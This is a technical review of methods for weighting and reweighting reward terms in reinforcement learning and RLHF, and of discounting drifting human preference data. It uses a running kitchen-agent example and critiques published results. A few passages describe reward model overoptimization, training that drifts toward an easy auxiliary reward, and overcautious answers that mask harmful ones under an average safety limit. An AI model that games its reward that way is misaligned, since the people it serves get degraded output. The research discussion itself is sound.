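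The multiplier can matter in REINFORCE, an older algorithm without that division, where it works like a change in step size. Accuracy under REINFORCE rose from 0.789 to 0.805 with the accuracy-focused weights and from 0.778 to 0.790 with the efficiency-focused ones, but fell from 0.798 to 0.788 with equal weights. All three changes are smaller than the largest one under GRPO, where the multiplier should have almost no effect. Lu and colleagues also saw large variation between identical REINFORCE runs and reported the fastest-converging of three for each method, so the evidence for the multiplier is weak.

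### Following the gradients

The second method from Lu and colleagues does change the weights. For each term i, it calculates the gradient g_i, the direction in which the network's parameters should move to raise that term. It then scores the term by

I_i = g_i · (g_1 + g_2 + ... + g_K)

The dot product of the two gradients is large when both are long and point the same way. So a term's score I_i is high if its own gradient is long, meaning that training can still raise the term quickly, or if raising it would also raise the others. The method then multiplies each weight w_i by exp(η I_i / μ), where η is a learning rate and a larger μ makes the weights change more slowly, and renormalises the weights.

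Lu and colleagues derive this rule by finding the weights that would most improve the unweighted sum of the terms after one more training step. They approximate the effect of that step as linear and add a penalty for moving the weights far from their previous values. Because the sum is unweighted, a user who thinks accuracy matters ten times as much as brevity can start the weights at that ratio, but the updates will treat the two as equally important. A natural fix would be to multiply each term in the sum by its importance.

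A term can have a long gradient without having been neglected. If all outputs satisfy a term, or all fail it, its gradient is almost zero, so the rule lowers its weight relative to a term on which the policy sometimes succeeds. The scoring scale also affects the gradient, because marking a term out of 100 instead of 10 multiplies the gradient's squared length by 100. Lu and colleagues avoid this difference in scale by scoring each term 0 or 1.

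They also prove that the ratio between any two weights stays bounded if the learning rate shrinks fast enough. The bound can be very loose. For three terms that start with equal weights, with gradient norms of at most 1 and update rates η/μ that add up to 1, it allows a ratio of about 400 to 1. In the experiment, the weights stayed much closer together than that. The weight on brevity fell quickly from a third to about 0.2, and most of the lost weight went to accuracy.

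With GRPO, the gradient method reached an accuracy of 0.836 with answers averaging 650 tokens. The best fixed weights matched that accuracy, but their answers averaged 831 tokens. With REINFORCE, the gradient method reached an accuracy of 0.802, compared with at most 0.764 for fixed weights. With RLOO, which compares each output with the average of the others, the gradient method produced shorter answers than the best fixed weights but was less accurate, at 0.820 compared with 0.830.

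The GRPO result is less impressive beside the earlier table, where fixed weights of 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375 gave an accuracy of 0.837 and 650 tokens, practically the same as the gradient method. The fixed-weight runs in the two comparisons used different training settings. For the gradient-method comparison, Lu and colleagues switched to a shrinking learning rate and effectively turned off clipping, which limits how far the policy moves in one update. Part of the method's apparent advantage may exist only because the baselines did worse under those settings.

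The gradient method reached its Pareto front in about six (9%) fewer steps on average than fixed weights. But its runs took about 24 hours, compared with 14 for the hypervolume method on the same number of chips, even though the gradient method calculated the extra gradients only for the middle layers. It doesn't save time, so a developer would choose it only for the better trade-off.

On two other models, Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, shorter answers were consistently less accurate, and both methods brought limited gains. Someone still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for brevity, because that can't be determined from training progress.

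### Giving more weight to what lags

Two methods from 2026 use only the average score on each reward term, which takes almost no computation. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, trained language models to choose chess moves and explain them in a fixed format. A program uses the rules or a chess engine to verify seven parts of each explanation, such as whether the move gives check, how likely it is to win and how play would continue.

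For each part k, the method keeps a running average m_k of its score, which lies between 0 and 1. After each training step this average becomes

(1 − α) m_k + α × (average score in the latest batch)

With α at about 0.13, one unusual batch moves the average only a little. The headroom is 1 − m_k, and the weight is proportional to exp(headroom / T), where a lower temperature T makes the weights more unequal. No weight may fall below 0.05, so the model keeps training on what it has already learned.

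These weights divide up only the reward for the explanation, so the reward for the move itself keeps its full value. This protects the main task better than M3HF's published rule, under which the original reward decays along with the others.

Kim and colleagues list a temperature of 1, at which the formula can't lower any of seven weights below about 0.058, so a floor of 0.05 would never apply. Yet they report that the weight for spotting checks fell to the floor within 20 steps. They may have used a variant they describe, which lowers the temperature when the headrooms differ widely, in that run.

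Predicting the engine's continuation was the hardest part. Its weight rose to 0.24 by the end of training, although its training score stayed below 0.05. Scores that low differ little between explanations, so even a large weight has little influence. Extra weight seems to help once the model has learned to succeed sometimes, and the comparison with fixed weights is consistent with this. Adapting the weights brought only modest gains for models first trained on 10,000 annotated positions. For models first trained on a million, it cut the average error in estimated winning chances from 21.97 to 18.66 percentage points and raised the overlap with the engine's continuation from 0.38 to 0.40.

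*JudgePanel*, by Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), applies a similar idea to a 14-billion-parameter model that compares two answers and picks the better one. The model writes out a discussion among several imaginary evaluators before giving its verdict. Four terms reward the verdict, the quality of the discussion, its efficiency and its format. Each has a target score, and every five steps the method compares the target with the latest batch average:

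gap = target − average score

proposed weight = old weight × (1 + 0.5 × gap) if the term is below target

proposed weight = old weight × (1 + 0.1 × gap) if it is at or above target

The method clips the proposed weight to a permitted range, then sets the new weight to 30% of the old weight plus 70% of the clipped proposal. Weights rise faster than they fall because 0.5 is larger than 0.1.

The published settings barely lower the format weight. The format target is 0.99 and the highest possible score is 1, so even a perfect score exceeds the target by only 0.01. At that score, the weight falls by 0.07% per update, or about 7% over 500 steps. Format becomes less important mainly because the other weights grow. The verdict term, for example, has a target of 0.95. If its score stays at 0.90, its weight doubles from 5 to its ceiling of 10 in roughly 200 steps. Terms that never reach their targets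 all end up at their ceilings, so the developer's choice of ceilings largely determines the final ratio between the weights.

Adapting the weights raised accuracy from 89.74% to 91.33% on RewardBench, a standard test for models that judge answers, and from 84.98% to 87.54% on RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to small differences in content. These runs used GDPO, the method from Liu and colleagues that standardises each term separately. Ordinary GRPO had similar gains, of 2.5 and 1.7 points. Elsewhere in the paper, Qian and colleagues give slightly different figures for the drops without adaptation, 1.73 and 2.30 points. Accuracy was higher with adaptation in all the comparisons, which makes this the most consistent evidence for adapting weights by training progress.

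It is still unclear whether the weights need to change during training, because an adaptive run may do better simply by finding a better ratio. To check, a researcher could take the final or average weights from an adaptive run and train a new model with those weights fixed from the start. Neither Kim's nor Qian's team reports this test. Lu and colleagues come closest, by accident. Their gradient method ended fairly near the accuracy-focused fixed weights and still produced shorter answers, but the changed training settings complicate that comparison too.

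### How the two kinds of rule differ

Suppose the kitchen agents' scores on delivery and tidiness both lie between 0 and 1, and the two terms start with equal weights. One rule, a simple stand-in for rules that reward progress, multiplies each weight by exp(5 × latest improvement) and renormalises. A second rule sets weights in proportion to exp(headroom), as in the chess experiment with a temperature of 1 and no floor.

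| Situation | Term | Previous score | Current score | Weight by improvement | Weight by headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidiness is stuck | Delivery | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| | Tidiness | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Tidiness starts to improve | Delivery | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| | Tidiness | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The two rules set opposite weights on tidiness while it is stuck and nearly the same weight once it starts to improve, so the choice between them depends on why a term is stuck. If the agents occasionally wipe a counter but the delivery reward masks the signal from tidiness, more weight on tidiness should help. If the layout leaves them nowhere to put dirty plates, the headroom rule puts 62% of the weight on something they can't learn and slows down delivery.

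Weighting by improvement carries the opposite risk, because it can keep adding weight to an easy term rather than to a harder and more important one. In bad cases, training can end up optimizing little besides an easy auxiliary reward. The method also depends on the difference between two noisy scores, which is usually harder to measure reliably than either score.

A possible compromise is to follow DORB's controller, which identifies what needs to improve from the lagging score and selects what to train on from past results. The kitchen's designer could put more weight on tidiness for a few rounds and keep the change only if the tidiness score improves.

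Neither rule uses any information about how much the owner cares. If she decides midway through training that tidiness matters twice as much to her, the scores in the table stay the same, and so do the weights.

### Weights that enforce a minimum

Some owners would find it easier to state a requirement than a weight. Suppose the kitchen's owner wants as many deliveries as possible, provided that tidiness averages at least 6 on the original scale. The standard way to train for this is to maximise delivery + λ × tidiness, where λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that the algorithm adjusts until the requirement holds. After each round it becomes

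λ + step size × (6 − average tidiness)

or zero if that would be negative. The weight rises while the kitchen is too messy and falls once it is tidier than required. Like the headroom rule, this gives more weight to a lagging term, but it stops when the term is good enough.

Policies A and B tie when 10 + 2λ = 6 + 9λ, which gives λ = 4/7. Below that value, A is better and its tidiness of 2 pushes λ up, while above it, B is better and its tidiness of 9 pushes λ down. Training therefore alternates between them, using A for 3/7 of the rounds and B for 4/7, and tidiness averages exactly 6. At the tie, the normalised delivery weight is 7/11, as it was for the fixed weighted sum, but here the requirement determines the mixture. The final checkpoint might still be only A or B, so the developer would have to keep both or average over them.

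Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) used this approach in *Safe RLHF*. They trained one model to score how helpful a chatbot's answers were and another to score how harmful they were, then maximised helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit. They also tried a range of fixed weights and reported that none balanced the two aims as well as the adjustable multiplier.

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues found that raising a component of a dialogue reward helped only up to a point, after which independent measures of quality got worse. They used multipliers to enforce constraints that held each component near it. They needed some access to the independent measures to find that point, so the method replaces the search for good weights with a search for good thresholds.

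A limit on the average can be met even when some cases remain poor. In the kitchen example, tidiness averages 6 but is still 2 on every shift run by A. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in language models, where overcautious answers to some prompts can offset harmful answers to others and keep the average within the limit. The paper proposes applying the safety constraint to every prompt instead.

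Lagrange multipliers also let the owner change her requirement without anyone having to work out a new weight. If she raises it from 6 to 7, the shortfall appears in the next update and λ starts to rise. The algorithm can't detect that her standards have changed, so she has to raise the number herself.

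## Discounting old preference data

If the kitchen owner keeps choosing which shifts she prefers and someone records the dates, her choices can show that her standards have changed, which training scores can't. Her current weights can then be estimated from those choices, and recent ones are usually better evidence than old ones.

On this view, the age discount should apply to the comparisons. M3HF applies it to the reward terms instead, so a term for tidy counters loses weight as it ages even if the owner still wants tidy counters. When the discount applies to comparisons, an old choice can lose weight without changing the fitted reward, as long as newer choices agree with it.

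### A reward that depends on the date

The dynamic Bradley-Terry model keeps the ordinary model's formula but lets the reward depend on time t, so r(x) becomes r(x, t). This model can fit an owner who chooses policy A 67% of the time in January and 18% in June. But estimating a separate reward for every day would leave only a few comparisons for each. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes et al., 2025) avoids this by estimating a single reward for the present and giving older comparisons less weight.

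They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO takes the reward from the policy itself. Apart from a constant that cancels in comparisons, the reward of output x is

r(x) = τ log(π(x) / π_ref(x))

where π(x) is the output's probability under the policy in training, π_ref(x) is its probability under a reference model, and τ controls how strongly training holds the two together. Their method, Non-Stationary DPO or NS-DPO, minimises

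sum over i of −γ^(T − t_i − 1) × log σ(r(x_i) − r(y_i))

Here a person preferred x_i to y_i at time t_i, T is the present, σ(z) is 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, the newest comparisons have a weight of 1, those 10 steps older have a weight of 0.60, and those 50 steps older have a weight of 0.08. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO. A developer with hand-made reward terms could use the same discounted loss to fit the weights of those terms, with r as their weighted sum.

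### Speed against noise

A low discount lets the estimate follow a change quickly but bases it on fewer comparisons. The effective sample measures this cost. It is the number of equally weighted comparisons that would give the same sampling error:

effective sample = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

With one comparison per step and a long history, the effective sample size equals (1 + γ) / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor per step. If the owner suddenly changes her mind, the choices she makes over the next k steps carry 1 − γ^k of the total weight. The new data outweigh the old once this share exceeds one half.

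The table applies this to an owner who chooses A over B 67% of the time before the change and 18% after it. The last column gives the approximate chance that the fitted reward would rank B above A at a given moment even if the owner's preferences hadn't changed.

| Discount per step | Effective sample | Steps until new data outweigh old | Steps until the ranking reverses, on average | Chance of a false reversal |
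|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 19 | 7 | 5 | 6% |
| 0.95 | 39 | 14 | 9 | 1% |
| 0.99 | 199 | 69 | 43 | Almost zero |

The ranking reverses before the new data outweigh the old because her new preference for B is stronger than her old preference for A. Collecting more comparisons per step enlarges the effective sample without lengthening the delay, so a chatbot company with thousands of raters can discount old data faster than one kitchen owner can.

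How quickly a discount reduces the weight of old comparisons also depends on the length of a step. At a discount of 0.95 per step, a comparison loses half its weight in about two weeks if a step is a day, and in more than a year if a step is a month.

### A budget for drift

Son and colleagues do not assume any particular pattern of change. They describe the reward at each step by a vector of parameters θ_t and limit the total distance that it travels:

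sum over t of ‖θ_(t+1) − θ_t‖ ≤ B

The budget B allows one large jump or many small moves. The proof also needs enough comparisons in every step and a reference model whose outputs vary in all the ways that affect the reward. It recommends a discount of

γ = 1 − √(B / (d T))

where d is the number of parameters and T the number of steps. More drift calls for faster forgetting, and more parameters call for slower forgetting because they take more data to estimate. In the paper's synthetic experiment, eight parameters travel a total distance of about 3.14 over 100 steps, so the formula gives a discount of about 0.94. In practice a developer would have to guess B.

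The main theorem bounds the regret, the expected reward the trained policy loses compared with the best policy for current preferences. For a fixed budget, the bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. Standard bounds for preferences that don't drift shrink with the square root, so halving them takes four times as much. The theorem covers a simple class of policies in which fixed features of an output determine its probability, and doesn't extend to training a whole language model.

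The guarantee also depends on drift slowing down. If preferences keep moving at a steady rate, B grows in proportion to the length of the history, and the bound gets larger as data accumulate. *PEARL* (2026), which proposes another method for handling changing preferences, excludes steady drift as unrealistic, on the grounds that preferences settle after a transition. That is plausible, but studies of real people have been too short to confirm it.

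### Experiments with simulated drift

Son and colleagues simulated all the drift in their experiments. In the synthetic experiment, the true parameters stayed fixed for the first third of the 100 steps, changed gradually in the second, and stayed fixed again in the last. Each step had 20 comparisons. NS-DPO ranked more than 80% of new pairs correctly at every discount from 0.5 to 0.97, and became more like ordinary DPO at discounts above 0.97.

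A sliding window that dropped everything older than 33 steps eventually did about as well as discounting but took more training. Wider windows did worse because they included conflicting choices. A wide range of discounts worked, perhaps partly because preferences had been stable for about 34 steps by the time of the test. An owner whose preferences were still changing would be harder to follow.

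The other experiments trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's open language model. In one experiment, a reward model labelled the comparisons up to a certain step and a different one labelled the rest. When the switch came at step 81, four fifths of the labels were out of date. A discount of 0.95 raised the last 20 steps' share of the weight from 20% to about 65%.

Discounting helped most when the switch came late and the two reward models disagreed on most pairs, raising accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. When they disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, NS-DPO and ordinary DPO did about equally well.

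Another experiment used survey answers on global issues and shifted the preferences from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO scored above 60%, compared with about 55% for methods without a discount. Adding the time step to each prompt made little difference. The experiment simulates a change in who answers, because no respondent changes their mind.

A third dataset moved from labels that favoured helpfulness to labels that favoured safety. Here the researchers calculated the discount from the date of the change:

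γ = 1 − log(100) / (100 − step of the change)

With a natural logarithm and a change at step 81, this gives 0.76. A developer wouldn't normally know when preferences changed, so these results probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. For the gradual version, in which NS-DPO led by more than 10 points, the printed formula swaps the two rewards, probably by mistake. As printed, it would make preferences jump to safety, drift back to helpfulness and jump to safety again.

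Without drift, NS-DPO matched ordinary DPO, but the test set had only 500 pairs, so a loss of two or three points would have been hard to detect. All the comparisons are also based on how well a model ranks pairs of existing outputs, and a model can improve at that without writing better text.

### Forgetting only what has changed

A uniform discount reduces the weight of all comparisons at the same rate as they age. If a company last collected comparisons about safety 100 steps ago, at γ = 0.95 they have 0.6% of the weight of new ones, even if nobody's view of safety has changed. Recent comparisons about style could then outweigh them.

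*PEARL* bases forgetting on prediction error, so it can keep preferences that still predict people's choices. In one simulation, 75% of users gradually inverted their preferences over the first three training epochs and then kept the new ones. *PEARL* overtook a greedy baseline at the fourth epoch and led it by 3.6 points at the tenth, because exploring while preferences were changing helped once they had settled.

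New preferences can damage an existing reward model even when the old data is not discounted. *FLoRA* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2025) started with a simulated robot that could close a drawer and added 200 comparisons that favoured closing it from the right. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reward model gave high scores to only a narrow set of behaviours. The robot learned to avoid the left side, but sometimes pushed the table instead of closing the drawer.

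FLoRA freezes the original reward model and learns a small correction. Each layer's weight matrix W becomes W + BA, where only the narrow matrices A and B are trained. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, this means learning 8,192 numbers instead of 65,536. B starts at zero, so the reward stays the same until training on the new comparisons changes it.

On the drawer task, FLoRA's combined score for the original task and the new style was on average 19.46% higher than the other methods'. It often needed fewer than 100 comparisons. A program supplied these comparisons, with about 10% deliberate errors in simulation. The experiments therefore show how to learn a new preference but not how people's preferences change. FLoRA works best when the new preference adds to the old one. If the owner has reversed her view, FLoRA may keep too much of her old reward because it is designed to preserve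 it.

Some people alternate between a few sets of preferences. The kitchen owner might want speed at lunch and tidiness before an inspection. A model with switching modes keeps a separate reward for each set and estimates which one applies now. Suppose it assigns a 5% chance that the owner has switched from the mode in which she chooses A 67% of the time to the one in which she chooses it 18% of the time. Each choice of B multiplies the odds that she has switched by about 2.5, so four in a row raise the chance to about 66%, ignoring further switches.

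That is faster than the nine steps in the table, and the old comparisons become useful again when she switches back. But the model has to know or learn the modes, and it will misread a preference that matches none of them. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) also goes beyond discounting by learning a model of how a robot user's reward changes.

### Adapting from a few recent choices

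Another option may be to leave the reward model unchanged and give it a few recent comparisons with each new question. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, study this idea for people whose preferences were not represented in the training data. They prove that a simple transformer, the type of network behind language models, can remain wrong about some people's preferences no matter how many of their choices it is given.

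An example with one feature shows why. Suppose two outputs differ by one unit in that feature, and a person's weight on it is θ. If each choice counts as +1 or −1, the average over many choices is tanh(θ/2), which is 0.46 for a weight of 1 and 0.96 for a weight of 4. The simple transformer can only multiply this average by a fixed number. Multiplying by 2.16 recovers the weight of 1 but turns the weight of 4 into 2.09. The transformer then predicts that a person whose weight is 4 chooses the output they prefer 89% of the time, when the true figure is 98%.

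Sun and colleagues conclude that adapting to unseen preferences from binary choices alone is fundamentally impossible, even for more expressive transformers. But the one-feature example suggests only that the simple transformer's fixed multiplication loses information that the choices contain, since an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit would recover both weights from enough choices.

Sun and colleagues add response times to preference comparisons, since people tend to decide quickly when they have a strong preference and slowly when the options are close. They report substantial improvements on synthetic data and on records of real human decisions. This could help most when there are few comparisons, because response time gives some idea of how strong each preference is.

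People can also answer quickly because they are careless. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Slower participants were somewhat less consistent, which would make sense if they found the choices close. But among the inconsistent participants, those whose decision rules shifted most between sessions answered faster than those whose rules stayed stable, possibly because they deliberated less.

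Current language models are also poor at inferring a changed preference from context. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) contains six months of generated conversation for each of 360 simulated users, in which life events change some of their preferences. Given five possible replies, the best of 25 models chose the one that suited the user's current preferences 52.8% of the time. The benchmark includes only questions that five models got wrong without the history, so the score partly reflects that filter. When a user stated the change in one sentence, two newer models' accuracy rose by 11 to 22 points. Asking people whether their preferences have changed may therefore work better than inferring it.

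### How inconsistent people are without drift

A person can answer the same question differently on different days without changing her mind. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which ten people returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot responses. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. Agreement was 73.9% when they had originally called one response much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

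The 68% agreement can be explained without drift. If people favored one response and independently chose it with probability 0.8 each time, their two answers would agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. An owner who chooses A 67% of the time would agree with herself only 56% of the time. Any claim about drift needs to be compared with the agreement rate expected without drift.

Some inconsistent ratings may not express a preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines cases in PRISM, a large dataset of chatbot ratings, where the same person scored the same response to the same prompt differently. In 57% of these cases, such as a reply to "Hello", the content gave no plausible basis for a stable preference. In another 32%, people could reasonably judge the response by conflicting standards. For example, one person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral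 answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Discounting older ratings would give the later score more weight, although it may be no more accurate.

### Evidence of real change

Keswani's team provides some of the best evidence on repeated comparisons. They analysed responses from 404 people who completed three to five sessions of 60 comparisons each over up to two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and more often when the comparison involved more trade-offs. These rates pool repeats within and across sessions, so they mix ordinary inconsistency with any drift in preferences.

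The fitted decision rules are more informative about drift. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, and agreement between the models fell slightly as the gap between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). For the 153 people who were least stable on both measures, a model trained on one session became less accurate as later choices came in, and the decline was clear in three of four tests. This is evidence of change within days, but for most people the change was small.

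Larger changes can follow events in people's lives. To calibrate HorizonBench, Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks about everyday preferences such as food, work style and risk. Participants named an event they expected in the next two weeks, rated six preferences it might affect, and rated them again afterwards. Of 470 events that took place or were under way, 17.5% moved two to five of the six ratings by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

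The figure depends heavily on the threshold, rising to 69.6% when moves of at least one point count and falling to 6.6% when only moves of at least four points do. Li and colleagues excluded cancelled and delayed events from this estimate, but those could serve as a control group. If ratings moved as much when the event didn't happen, the cause would be ordinary inconsistency or something else in people's lives. The participants were also unusual, since about 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. The questions were mostly about daily life rather than AI outputs.

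There is less evidence about longer periods. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) had one annotator re-rate images after six months. Agreement was moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The paper attributes the differences to the annotator becoming more sensitive to errors in how images represented people. This resembles the owner who notices plates on the floor, but a single annotator can't show how common such changes are.

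*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) followed eight people for two weeks and found differences between their immediate and later judgements of chatbot outputs. Later judgements can reflect what happened after someone used the advice, so these differences may come from new information rather than new preferences.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 of PRISM's 1,500 participants after two years. Models trained on the original ratings still beat an untuned model in blind conversations with these people, so preference data can remain useful for at least two years. Some of this advantage may come from general habits such as longer or more flattering answers. Training on a person's own ratings added little beyond training on everyone's, so the result is stronger evidence about shared preferences than about individual ones. Researchers could use the linked surveys that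 Kirk and colleagues released to measure drift over the two years directly.

### Separating drift from other changes

Preference data can appear to drift even when no individual's preferences have changed. Suppose 80% of a panel choose A 67% of the time and the other 20% choose it 18% of the time. If recruitment reverses those proportions, the overall share for A falls from 57% to 28%. This counts as preference drift if the population the system serves has changed in the same way. Otherwise, only the sample has changed. A new mix of prompts can have a similar effect. For instance, safer answers may win more often because more prompts ask for dangerous advice.

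To rule out these explanations, a researcher can ask the same people to judge the same stored outputs again, with the repeats unmarked and all items in random order. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing style, did this with two annotators who marked text as annoying or not. The first annotator kept the original label on 61 of 80 hidden repeats, and the second on 67. The second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels for papers from 2026 rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labelled on different days. Because the order was random, the rise affected all groups of items alike and did little harm to comparisons between them.

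Annotators' working habits can change too. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three people labelled the sentiment of tweets in Setswana, and agreement between them fell by more than 32 points over eight batches. Two of them showed signs of labelling without much thought. If people rating preferences became less careful in the same way, discounting their older ratings would give the most weight to their least careful work. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a five-day study of 992 people, found that repeated contact with an AI system can also change how people behave.

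Most existing datasets can't support these checks. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the datasets available for analysis typically record the prompt, the two responses and the choice. Widely used datasets often lack repeated items or dates, and without dates, preferences can't be discounted by age. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) calls for preference datasets with longer time horizons.

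A developer who knows when each comparison was made can hold back the most recent ones and test which discount factor γ predicts them best. If γ = 1 (no discounting) does as well as 0.95, the data give no reason to discount. If 0.95 does better, something has changed, and hidden repeats can help show whether it was people's preferences.

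## Keeping the reward terms fixed and changing the policy's trade-off

Suppose an age-discounted fit shows that the kitchen owner's delivery weight has fallen from 0.7 to 0.4. With the methods described so far, the agents would have to train on the new reward, and their old behaviour would continue until they finished. Training them for many weightings beforehand avoids this delay. When the owner's preferences change, the system needs only a new weight vector and can act on it from the next shift.

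A developer can store a set of policies and pick the best one for the current weights, or train a single network that takes the weights as an input. Both designs keep the return on each reward term separate, because a developer can't reweight the terms once they are summed.

### A stored set of policies

Natarajan and Tadepalli (2005), in *Dynamic Preferences in Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, proposed storing a set of policies. They argued that a small number of policies may cover the infinitely many weight vectors well. When the weights change, their method saves the current policy and its return on each reward term. It then uses the new weights to total each saved policy's returns and continues training from the policy with the highest total. They showed that a small set was enough in a network routing problem and in a version of Buridan's ass, the puzzle about a donkey that cannot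 choose between two equally attractive meals.

If the kitchen gets a new policy, D, with returns of 9 on delivery and 6 on tidiness, policy C (8 and 5) drops out because D beats it on both terms. Policies A (10 and 2) and B (6 and 9) stay. The table shows the weighted totals.

| Delivery weight | A | D | B | Chosen policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 8.7 | 6.3 | A |
| 0.7 | 7.6 | 8.1 | 6.9 | D |
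| 0.4 | 5.2 | 7.2 | 7.8 | B |

A and D tie when 10w + 2(1 − w) = 9w + 6(1 − w), which gives w = 0.8. D and B tie at w = 0.5. So the system runs A above 0.8, D between 0.5 and 0.8, and B below 0.5. If no better policy exists, each weighting has an optimal policy among these three, and choosing between them takes only a few multiplications.

An incomplete set of policies can still be useful. If the developer had never trained D, the owner's score would drop by at most about 0.8. That drop occurs at a weight of 7/11, where A and B both score about 7.1 and D would have scored 7.9.

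Barrett and Narayanan (2008), in *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria*, showed how to find the whole set at once. For each action, their algorithm records every combination of returns that is best under some weighting, whereas an ordinary algorithm records only the best return under one weighting. Their example is a guinea pig in a maze with four stashes of food, worth (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.4) in hay and carrot. The algorithm drops the last stash because, like policy C when compared with A and B, it is not the best choice under any weights. In a small game about gathering two resources while avoiding attack, six policies were enough to include an optimal one for every set of non-negative weights.

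### One network for every weighting

Storing policies separately is wasteful when they have a lot in common, as A and D probably do. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2019) instead trains one neural network for all weightings. The network takes an image of the environment and the current weights, and estimates each action's future return on each reward term. The agent multiplies these estimates by the weights and usually takes the action with the highest total. The weights have to be an input because an action's return depends on what the agent does next, which depends on the weights.

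The training procedure has two safeguards against forgetting. The network trains on each stored experience twice, once with the current weights and once with a randomly chosen earlier weight vector. The agent also keeps a second store of past episodes, selected so that their returns differ widely. Without this second store, an agent that had spent months delivering dishes would have few examples of cleaning to learn from when the owner changed her mind. The agent stores each reward term separately, so the algorithm can rescore old experience under new weights. This avoids the mismatch between old rewards and new weights that Keddouri and colleagues blamed for much of the failure in their landmark task.

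Abels and colleagues tested this in Minecart, a simulation in which a cart collects two kinds of ore and burns fuel. The weights represent the prices of ore and fuel, and each of seven policies is optimal in a different region of the weight space. In one condition, the weights changed to new random values every 50,000 steps. In the other, they moved steadily towards a new random target over ten episodes. The table shows how far each method fell short of the best possible return under the current weights, averaged over ten runs. All three methods used the second store of episodes.

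| Method | Rare changes, whole run | Rare changes, last 250,000 steps | Constant change, whole run | Constant change, last 250,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network that doesn't receive the weights | 0.285 | 0.207 | 0.430 | 0.319 |
| Stored set of networks | 0.191 | 0.063 | 0.746 | 0.709 |
| One network that receives the weights | 0.180 | 0.068 | 0.219 | 0.064 |

When changes were rare, the stored set eventually did as well as the weight-conditioned network, though it took longer. Under constant change, it did worse than a network that never received the weights. Each stored policy had too little training for its estimated returns to be accurate, so the algorithm kept going back to old policies whose returns it overestimated. Even a small error can lead to the wrong choice of policy. If the kitchen's designer believed that A scored 5 on tidiness instead of 2, A would total 8.5 at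 a delivery weight of 0.7 and beat D.

People's preferences probably resemble the condition with rare changes more closely, since the repeated surveys in the previous section found only small changes over days for most people. When changes were rare and the networks had an ordinary memory of recent episodes, a weight-conditioned network that trained only on the current weights had a shortfall of 0.347, slightly worse than the 0.324 of the network that never received the weights. Training on earlier weights as well helped considerably, reducing its shortfall to 0.253.

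Minecart tests only whether an agent can follow weights that a program has already given it. The agents also kept learning throughout the run, so the experiment doesn't quite show that a new weight vector is enough without further training. Li (2024), in *Multi-expert Preference Alignment in Reinforcement Learning*, designed a method intended to produce a policy that needs no further training when preferences shift. It trains a single policy in many parallel copies of the environment under different weightings. Buet-Golfouse and Pahwa (2023), in *Robust Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Preferences*, also model how preferences change over time.

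### Inferring the weights from the situation

All these methods need a weight vector, which the owner may not supply. In *Learning What Matters Now*, Cao, Quan and colleagues (2026) let the agent infer the weights from its circumstances. Their method, Dynamic Preference Inference, runs the following steps at every moment.

1. A network reads the last three states, which include things like the remaining time and energy, and outputs a probability distribution over weight vectors.
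2. The agent draws eight candidate weight vectors from the distribution.
3. For each candidate, a second network predicts the return on every term. The agent keeps the candidate with the highest weighted total.
4. A weight-conditioned policy chooses the action.

Training pushes the distribution towards weights that give a high weighted return, with a penalty for moving too far from roughly even weights. One further term keeps the weights pointing in the same direction as the returns, and another keeps the first network's prediction close to the candidate the agent picks.

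The third step is a strange way to find out what somebody wants. Suppose the candidate delivery weights in the kitchen are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. With the best policy for each, the totals are 9.2, 7.5 and 8.7, so the agent would pick 0.9, which has the highest total, whoever the owner was. If the designer scored tidiness out of 100, it would pick 0.1. The rule favours whichever objective is currently going well, and Cao and colleagues say they want to discourage caring about objectives that are currently out of reach. That may help an agent finish a task under pressure, but an owner whose kitchen is hopelessly untidy may care even more about tidiness.

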